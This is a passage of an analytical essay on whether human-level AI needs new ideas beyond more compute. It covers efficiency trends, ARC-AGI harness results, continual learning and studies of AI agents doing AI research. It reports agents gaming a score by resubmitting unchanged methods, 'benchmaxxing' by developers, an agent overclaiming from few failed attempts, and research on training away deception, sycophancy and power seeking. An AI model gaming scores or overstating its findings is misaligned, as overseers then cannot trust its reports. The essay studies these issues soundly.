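If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, efficiency can appear to improve every year without anyone inventing anything. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer each year with a larger compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, which would register as no progress. Someone who extrapolates the first figure may believe that new ideas are arriving steadily when developers are only scaling up an old one.

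Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales, but suggest this may instead be because developers' budgets were growing, which led them to look for methods that work well at large scale. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for different methods and found them. We can't test this against the historical record, since budgets grew throughout.

Large compute budgets also seem to have helped researchers recognise good ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

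### The case for many small changes

Genewein and colleagues take the opposite view, attributing efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes that add up rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. They cite a 2023 paper by Ding and colleagues for this and offer no measurements of their own. Older evidence from other fields is consistent with their view. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* quotes a 2013 survey by Grace, which found that improvements in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving tended to be incremental and formed fairly smooth curves.

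The best recent support comes from Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), which reported on models trained with every combination of seven public model designs and seven public text collections, dating from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget tested, $10^{19}$ operations, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while improvements in model design cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from a far larger sweep of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text would improve a model. Researchers developed the newer collection by repeatedly testing what to keep and what to discard, and automated systems could run such tests too.

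The data result and Gundlach and colleagues' result are compatible because they cover different periods. The transformer already existed by 2019, so the data experiment compares one transformer with another and leaves out the largest jump, which was the move to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues include that jump but did not test data. Together, the results suggest one rare, very large change followed by years of smaller ones, of which better data was perhaps the most important. Better data also helps to explain why, as Epoch AI observes, models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which methods whose benefits depend on scale can't easily explain.

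The experiment probably understates what the smaller design changes achieved. The Dwarkesh Podcast argues that their main contribution was to make very large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures that are rare in small models. A measure based on saved operations captures little of that benefit. Better data may also matter less to large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text.

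### Reasoning models as a test case

OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train these models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

There is a good argument that training language models with reinforcement learning was a new idea, because it changed what they learn from. Initial training rewards a model for predicting existing text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for solving a problem, even by steps that no person wrote down. It also gave developers a second use for compute, since a model can improve its answer by working on it for longer. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the benchmark composite with reasoning and 41 without it.

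In a 2025 study, Ho and colleagues call reasoning models a "paradigm shift". A forecast based on the trend up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But their best estimate for when progress sped up is April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model came out. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none.

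One can argue equally well that reasoning models were a refinement, since they are still transformers and start from the same kind of initial training. Genewein and colleagues place them within the current paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures. The techniques behind reasoning models were also familiar. AlphaZero had learned by reinforcement learning years before, and users had already found that language models did better when asked to reason step by step.

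The measured gain from reasoning models was also much smaller than the transformer's. Epoch AI lists an estimate by Ho and Berg that early reasoning models improved results on tests of science and competition mathematics by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would. That is a little over three doublings of compute, compared with 8.5 for the move from LSTMs to transformers. The estimate somewhat overstates the gain because it counts only training compute, and reasoning models need much more computation for every answer.

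On balance, reasoning models came from a new idea about training and needed no new architecture. Running the same program faster would not have produced them, because it would still have learned only to predict text. But people found the idea by combining known methods, and it seems to have become useful only once models had been scaled up enough. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. The case therefore gives some reason to think AI systems could advance the field by recombining existing techniques, but less reason to think they could do so without growing budgets.

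### What efficiency can't measure

The tenfold estimate for reasoning models assumes that the older method would have reached the same scores with ten times the compute. That may be true for these tests, but it isn't necessarily true for every ability. Gundlach and colleagues note that the efficiency gain can be undefined where the old method levels off too early, so even an important idea would appear in the data as a missing value if it made something possible for the first time.

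The yearly fall in the compute needed to match last year's model is a poor measure of some past advances. For example, training models to follow instructions made them far more useful without making their initial training any more efficient. Even a sixtyfold yearly fall doesn't show that the same methods will reach AGI.

The history is also a weak guide to how often large ideas arrive. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures, since the largest past gain came from one. But they found only one such transition between 2012 and 2023, and a single case is not enough to estimate a rate or to show that another is necessary. In the same experiments, transformers kept improving with scale across the range tested, and the results don't indicate where that improvement ends.

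## Does human-level general intelligence need ideas that current systems lack?

One change of architecture in eleven years can't show whether AGI needs another. People who think it does therefore argue from what today's systems can't do. Their argument has three premises:

1. Human-level general intelligence requires certain abilities that current AI systems lack.
2. More compute, used with the same methods, will not supply those abilities.
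3. Faster code amounts to more compute.

If all three claims hold, faster code can't reach AGI. The third is true of code optimisation in the strict sense, which has the same effect as adding chips. The other two are disputed. A critic can challenge the first by showing that a supposedly missing ability has appeared, or by arguing that AGI doesn't need it. Whether the second holds depends largely on what counts as "the same methods".

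### Scaling alone, or scaling with additions

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted in early 2025 that nobody will reach human-level AI merely by scaling up large language models, the kind of model that powers ChatGPT and Claude (Fortune, 2025). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, found similar doubts among researchers when it surveyed 475 people for a 2025 panel report. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

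There are several reasons to be cautious about the 76 percent figure. The Decoder reports that 67 percent of the participants came from academia, where few people train the largest models. Participants could also choose which topics to answer. According to AAAI (2025), only 31 percent answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 percent may rest on far fewer than 475 answers. The first reasoning models were only months old at the time. "Scaling up" is also vague, so someone who expected AGI from today's neural networks plus a better memory could have answered either way. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* overstates the result, because an approach can be incomplete without being wrong.

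Genewein and colleagues distinguish, as the survey did not, between "evolutions" of the current recipe and a "paradigm shift". They describe the recipe as training a large transformer on human-produced data, refining it in further stages, freezing its weights, and then boosting it with step-by-step reasoning, retrieval and tools. They report "relatively broad consensus" that this is not enough for AGI. But they class most of the proposed remedies as evolutions, including much longer context, learning after deployment and more training in interactive environments. They expect AGI to need some of these, and they think the present paradigm may develop fairly smoothly towards AGI without a paradigm shift.

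On this account, premise 2 is true if "the same methods" means exactly the methods used today, and uncertain if it also includes whatever researchers can add to them. The first reading is enough for the argument against faster code. A new kind of memory changes what a model computes, so it counts as a new idea even if nobody would call it a breakthrough.

Some sceptics expect that human-level intelligence will require a breakthrough. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules, because he thinks networks alone lack formal reasoning and dependable models of the world.

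Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more optimistic. Fortune quotes his view that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which would have left little time to invent and scale a new paradigm. He bases this view on the steady upward trend that Anthropic sees in the abilities it measures. Others think nothing essential is missing. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* notes that the physicist who coined the term and the chief executive of Nvidia had both recently said that AGI was already here.

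### Can compute stand in for an idea?

In theory, enough compute can replace almost any idea. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as search, whether for an explanation that fits the evidence (prediction) or for a course of action that works (planning). An open-ended search gets better the longer it runs, so even a crude method would eventually approach the theoretical maximum.

Blind search requires a prohibitive amount of compute. If a system tries every possible program up to a certain length, each extra bit of length doubles the work, so ten times as much compute extends the search by only slightly more than three bits.

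Practical systems narrow their search by building in assumptions about where good answers lie, called inductive biases. A strong chess engine, for example, examines only a small fraction of possible continuations. But the assumptions that make a search feasible can also exclude the answer. A model that can take in only a fixed amount of text at once can't use a fact outside that limit, and training it for longer doesn't help. Genewein and colleagues conclude that, in practice, continued progress will require new ideas as well as more compute.

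They make this argument about the step from AGI to superintelligence. It applies below human level only if some assumption built into current models limits them before they reach that level, and the theory can't show whether any does. Each ability that sceptics say is missing has to be examined individually.

### Learning an unfamiliar task from little experience

A person can work out the rules of a simple new game in minutes. Chollet considers this kind of efficient learning the essence of intelligence. ARC Prize, the foundation behind his ARC puzzles, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, a system that can't learn new skills as efficiently as people do isn't AGI.

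In the first two versions of the benchmark, a system sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March 2026, found that the best AI score fell from 90.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 to 54.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, while people scored close to 100 percent on both. The survey took the drop as confirmation of a lasting limitation, that all current ways of training AI accumulate capabilities without compressing them intelligently. But scores on ARC-AGI-2 had been at 3.0 percent in May 2025, and by September 2026, about six months after the survey, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.0 percent.

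ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to attribute to pattern matching. It puts the player into a turn-based game with no instructions and no stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares the number of actions that the AI and a person need to complete each level:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

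An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person it is compared with earns 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1 percent. At launch, that person was the second-best of ten first-time players. People had solved all 135 environments, while the best of the leading models scored 0.37 percent. ARC Prize's revised paper replaced that figure with 0.50 percent, for a different model.

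Semafor reported at the time that Chollet thought any rapid improvement in these scores would represent real progress towards AGI. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same standard conditions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize acknowledges that it wrongly expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems eventually solved. With better memory support, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

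This is strong evidence against the claim that current systems can't learn an unfamiliar task quickly, at least if the task is a small game with fixed rules. It bears much less on Sutskever's complaint, which also concerns how much data a model needs in training. Astra learned each game in few moves, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't count that earlier experience, although Chollet's own measure of intelligence does.

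Results from the year's competition for independent teams suggest that better methods, as well as larger models, raised the scores. In *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on the news site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) reports that the winning ARC-AGI-2 entry reached 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner, and that all the winning entries can run offline. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to adaptation during the test. If that's right, at least some of the progress came from the kind of ideas Marcus recommends.

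### The harness and the target

Astra's widely quoted score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 comes from a harness called the Provider Adapter, not from ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the part of the scaffold that passes information to a model and manages its memory. The standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and lets it keep written notes during a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that they fit in its context window.

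| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. But GPT-5.6 Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness. TNW still calls the jump from 7.8 to 62.7 percent enormous.

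OpenAI had objected to the standard harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense the conversation. On this view, the earlier scores were low because the model kept losing its previous reasoning.

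ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of special harnesses, because their designers can build their own intelligence into them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent with a harness that people had built for a game they knew, but it scored zero on an unfamiliar game. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because its memory features are general, available to any developer, and contain no strategy for any particular game. But the 99.9 percent is still the score of a model combined with its memory software. Chollet argues that a true AGI shouldn't need task-specific human help, which is compatible with giving it a working memory.

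Developers also aim for high scores on famous benchmarks. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication, though an engineer at another company said that such scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch.

Results on other tests give the sceptics a better argument. On an index of general ability run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra at first scored no higher than the model it replaced, and it did worse on customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. A large general improvement in the ability to learn should have raised scores on more tests. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and Astra shared first place in the version of 7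 September 2026, so the evidence is mixed.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. These caveats are fair, but the score still contradicts the older claim that models of this kind could never learn such games.

In the table, the same weights went from 62.7 to nearly 100 percent because the software around them handled memory differently. On the games that both harnesses solved, runs with the adapter also used 49 percent fewer tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The gain came from a small design change that OpenAI could describe as two settings, not from more compute or faster execution of the same computation.

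### Learning after deployment

A new employee who makes a mistake will usually avoid repeating it. A model with frozen weights can do this only with a record outside its weights, such as a file of notes. Learning that continues after training is called continual learning, and the main technical obstacle is that training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before.

Many people count continual learning and memory among the most important abilities that current systems lack. According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel faulted current systems because they can't learn continuously and lack the structured memory of past events that people have. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because a model doesn't remember what people tell it.

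By 2026, models had become much better at working around the problem within a single task. ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code while playing a maze-like game with guards. Astra wrote a program to find paths, then one for combat, then one to predict how patrols would move, and it checked those predictions against what it saw. In other games it recorded the positions and movements of objects in a compact notation of its own. This resembles what a person learns from an afternoon with a puzzle. But the model's weights don't change, and improvement within a single game is weak evidence about how well a model would learn in a job that lasts for months.

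More compute can supply part of the missing ability. A developer could use it to give a model a longer context, so that the model has more of its past in view. In a standard transformer, however, the compute needed to compare every piece of text with every other grows with the square of the length, so ten times the compute for that step allows only about 3.2 times as much text. Genewein and colleagues describe newer architectures whose compute needs grow in direct proportion to length, so ten times the compute would handle ten times the text. Faster code would postpone a limit that a change of architecture could remove.

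AGI requires continual learning under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but not under the one in OpenAI's charter. Continual learning is probably the clearest example of something current methods lack, but researchers have many partial solutions to try, and the case that AGI needs a wholly new paradigm is weaker.

### Models of the physical world

People can predict that a full cup will spill if they tip it, without having to tip it. AI researchers call an internal representation that supports such predictions a world model. LeCun considers a world model essential for human-level intelligence and doubts that a system can acquire one from text.

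The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI gives the underlying argument. Writers rarely state what everybody already knows, so text leaves out much of common sense. Video shows more, but a system that only watches never finds out what different actions would have led to. It therefore tends to learn which events occur together, while a system that acts can test which events cause others. The chapter traces the view that intelligence requires a body to a 1991 paper by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks remains doubtful about current methods. On 1 January 2026, he predicted that deployed robots would still be far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

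Genewein and colleagues raise a related problem for AI agents that work only on a computer. A record of somebody else's decisions often omits what that person knew, so a model that imitates the decisions may draw false conclusions from its own actions. Suppose a model is trained on records in which doctors prescribed a drug after seeing a test result that the records don't mention. It may learn to prescribe the drug without the test, and then treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient is ill. More records of the same kind won't correct this, but letting the model act and see the consequences during training can. Developers have already begun to make this change in training method.

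The chapter doesn't support the strongest version of the sceptics' claim. It says a body is sufficient for learning about causes but not strictly necessary, and it identifies no intrinsic obstacle so far to embodied agents with human-level performance. Simulations can provide some of the necessary interaction, but they leave out whatever their designers didn't know about or lacked the resources to model.

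Recent evidence is encouraging but narrow. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. But one failure in 25 would be a lot for a human sorter, and a production line is far more predictable than a kitchen. Astra can build working models of unfamiliar games, which shows that language-based systems can represent how an environment behaves. But these games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

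Many definitions of AGI, including those of Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out physical work, so clumsy robots would not prevent a system from meeting them. A poor grasp of causes would still be an obstacle, because it would also cause mistakes in work such as business planning and medical diagnosis.

### Reliability over long tasks

The AAAI panel also listed long-term planning as a weakness of current systems. Long tasks are difficult partly because errors accumulate, and partly because an agent has to notice when its plan has failed and make another. Karpathy calls the effort to fix this weakness a "march of nines", in which each step, from 90 to 99 percent reliability and then from 99 to 99.9, takes about as much work as getting to 90 percent did.

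METR measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Scientific American reports a few minutes for GPT-4 and about two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, the longest time that METR's current tasks can reliably measure. Of the four abilities, completing long tasks has improved most steadily, which supports Amodei's side.

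But a model that succeeds half of the time is unreliable by the standards of most jobs. Suppose a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours is equally likely to fail in every hour of work. It would complete a 40-hour task about 18 percent of the time. The longest task it could complete 99 percent of the time would take a person only about 14 minutes. These numbers are only illustrative, because real failures aren't spread so evenly and an agent that checks its work can recover from some of them.

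False statements are another source of unreliability. Genewein and colleagues suggest that they may be hard to eliminate within the current method, because the text a model learns from doesn't label how certain each claim is. On one of Artificial Analysis's knowledge tests, Astra's rate of such errors was 51 percent, down from its predecessor's 92 percent, which is a large improvement but still a poor result. The trend so far does not show whether better versions of the same training will bring the rate close to zero.

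### The abstraction barrier

A deeper objection is that current systems work only with concepts that people have already invented. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) claimed that AI at the time almost entirely lacked the ability to form humanlike concepts. Astra's game notation is evidence against such a broad claim, although Astra was already familiar with ideas such as length, rotation and position.

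Genewein and colleagues discuss a more demanding version, which they call the abstraction barrier and credit to co-author Alexander Lerchner. Physicists needed a long time and took many wrong turns to extract the concept of force from observation, whereas a language model receives it ready-made in text. Lerchner argues that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an agent that experiences the world and connects its symbols to physical reality. Current models may therefore owe their superhuman results to speed and memory, and their rapid progress on human-designed tests may slow once they reach the limits of human knowledge.

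The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as usual, but the text contains only the science known before Newton and the industrial age. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus or any theory of gravity or electromagnetism to build on.

This seems right, but no individual from that period would have done it either. According to the paper, whole societies took thousands of years to reach our present concepts. People inherit most of their ideas, as models do, and hardly anyone adds a fundamental one. Genewein and colleagues present the barrier as a possible obstacle between AGI and superintelligence that might hold individual systems near human level. We can't conclude from it that AI will fall short of the median adult. It matters more for definitions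 of AGI that require AI to do everything the best scientists can, and for whether AI could find the ideas needed for its own development.

### Findings that would refute each side

The cleanest test would keep the training recipe fixed and change only the amount of compute. If the larger model could do a job for months and learn from its mistakes as a new employee does, with no new memory system or training method, premise 2 would be false for continual learning. If a hundredfold increase in compute did not improve this ability, but a different method produced it with the original amount of compute, those who expect scaling to suffice would be wrong about that ability.

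Companies have little reason to run this test. They want the best product, so they normally change a model's data, training method and size together. The rise from 3.0 to 95.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2 refutes predictions that systems of this general kind would stay stuck, but it does not show how much of that rise more compute alone would have produced.

Sceptics can make their position easier to test by naming a missing ability and a measure of it in advance, as ARC Prize did with action efficiency. Those who respond to each success by choosing a harder test may still be right, since every test so far has covered only a small part of what people do, but their claim can't be refuted unless someone says what is missing. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation, where the goal isn't fixed beforehand. If systems built with current methods did well on such a test on first exposure,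 under the standard harness, the case for a missing paradigm would be much weaker.

Optimists should name a date or a budget for the same reason. Amodei's "as early as 2026" describes only a possibility, so it won't be false even if the year passes without such a system. A forecast that today's methods will reach a stated level of reliability with ten times the compute could turn out false, and that would be informative.

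AGI might also arrive through a long series of modest additions, such as better memory, more interactive training and software that checks a model's work. If it did, both the view that AGI needs a new paradigm and the view that running today's program faster is enough would be wrong.

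## Can AI systems produce the new ideas themselves?

If AGI requires a learning method that nobody has found yet, making code faster won't produce it. People will have to find the method unless AI systems can do that research themselves. If they can, recursive self-improvement could continue past the limits of the current method, because the systems would also be finding new methods.

An AI system could advance AI without inventing something as important as the transformer. People created reasoning models by combining known techniques, and they improved training data through years of trial and error. An AI might do either kind of work without a completely original idea. Self-rewriting programs are poor evidence of whether it could, because they have mostly changed the scaffold (the code around the model) and not the learning method.

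Research involves many tasks, and AI could be good at some and bad at others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company. The list is modeled on a US database that economists use to track which parts of a job machines can do. According to Envisioning, it has six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. To judge originality, it's enough to distinguish between choosing a question, proposing an idea, running the experiment and judging the result. AI systems have made the most progress in running the experiment.

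### Running the experiment

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on all of these steps except choosing the question. Salvaggio's doubts about automated research come from this study. The team took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent had six days to answer each question and write a paper, which the original authors then reviewed as conference referees would. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the findings weren't yet online.

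One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it started with. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on model use, plus a budget for renting graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI models.

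The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but not to help with the research. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

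The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on tables scored 1. The referees criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to understand.

### Proposing an idea

Both referees found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable, interesting and similar to their own early approaches, so these first ideas were not the main problem. The referees gave one paper 3 out of 4 for originality and the other 2 out of 4, and neither paper scored higher on quality, clarity or significance than on originality.

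But an idea can seem promising and still fail when somebody tries it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), a study by Si and colleagues, followed earlier work in which reviewers had judged AI-generated research ideas more novel than those of human experts. The researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out ideas from both sources, assigned at random so that the better experimenters wouldn't all end up with the human ideas. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how far the average scores moved from their original values:

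| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers who read only the proposals rated the AI's ideas as more effective than the human ones, 6.00 to 4.83. After execution, the AI's ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, though that difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers of a proposal have to predict how an experiment will turn out, and they evidently overestimated the AI's ideas. The AI in this 2025 study never got to revise an idea after seeing it fail.

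Newer systems can produce new ideas themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The project, which involved Anthropic, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each trial took about half an hour on one GPU. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

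On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the untrained model behaves well 40 percent of the time and the trained one 70 percent, the method has closed half of the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't neglect any one benchmark. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

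For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these problems each spent up to eight hours developing ideas, producing 30 that covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method had the highest score of roughly 150 they tested. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, it would be about one. Luck can't fully explain the agents' results, because their leading methods also improved results on all ten benchmarks they had never seen. Selected methods also worked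 on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Most of the agents' methods were variations on published ones. On sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own better answers, an approach that builds on work from 2023. The range of ideas did not widen as scores rose. Still, an AI judge rated the winning methods about as novel as the human ideas, with scores of 39 versus 36 on sycophancy and 42 versus 41 on power seeking. When the researchers required more novelty, the ratings rose to 64 and 66, respectively. In a separate conversational test, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. AI systems can evidently produce unusual ideas on request, but they need experiments to find out which ones work.

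Another trial came closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The trial shows that an AI can refine its successor's training, but it couldn't have produced a new way of learning because Sonnet could choose only the data, not the training method.

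### Judging the result

Chen's agents received a score after every attempt, but the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what counted as good evidence, and did so badly. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. One referee called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion.

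Both agents had AI reviewers to criticise their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human referees later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A reliable AI reviewer could help train better AI researchers by rewarding work it rated highly. But this study can't show that its reviewer was reliable, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews focus on technical soundness and give less weight to novelty than expert reviews do. An AI researcher trained on such a reviewer's ratings might produce careful papers with no new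 ideas.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks that are hard to supervise, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading people to trust wrong answers. Even on tasks with clear scores, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

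Two papers are a small sample, and the referees knew that an AI had written them. Some leading members of the team had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, a bias they disclose. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. But a repeat of the experiment on tables, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, had most of the same failures. Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. In trial runs, agents that did no step-by-step reasoning wrote worse papers, so research judgement may improve as reasoning does. The results are good evidence about the models of mid-2026 but weak evidence of any permanent limit.

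### Choosing the question

People chose the question in all of these studies. Chen and colleagues tested whether agents needed a human's idea to start from, and 30 runs with one did no better than 30 without. But the agents chose only how to pursue the goal. The researchers had picked the ten failures and the benchmarks, and they note that if nobody has thought to measure a kind of misbehaviour, the agents have nothing to improve.

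Choosing good questions matters for AGI because somebody first has to notice what current systems lack. A researcher who decides that a model should keep learning after deployment must also work out how to measure that, and a poor measure could send thousands of AI agents after the wrong goal. AI systems might also be good at choosing questions, but few experiments have tested this. If they aren't, people can keep doing it themselves, and AI could still find new methods.

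### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have much more experience with automated research than outside academics. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

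Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. It did not reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

The rise is too large to dismiss, but the index does not measure originality, because it combines the different steps of research into one percentage. If choosing questions and judging results made up a tenth of the work, Claude could lead the other 90 percent while people made every important decision about what to study and what to believe. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method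 for comparing results across companies. Outside checks also have limits, such as the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 60 percent of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30 percent of them without help.

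"Intern" is a fair description of this, because a good intern can carry out a project and sometimes suggests something clever, but someone more senior decides whether the project was worth doing. Neither company's figures show how often an AI proposed an idea that changed the design of a later model.

### New mathematics

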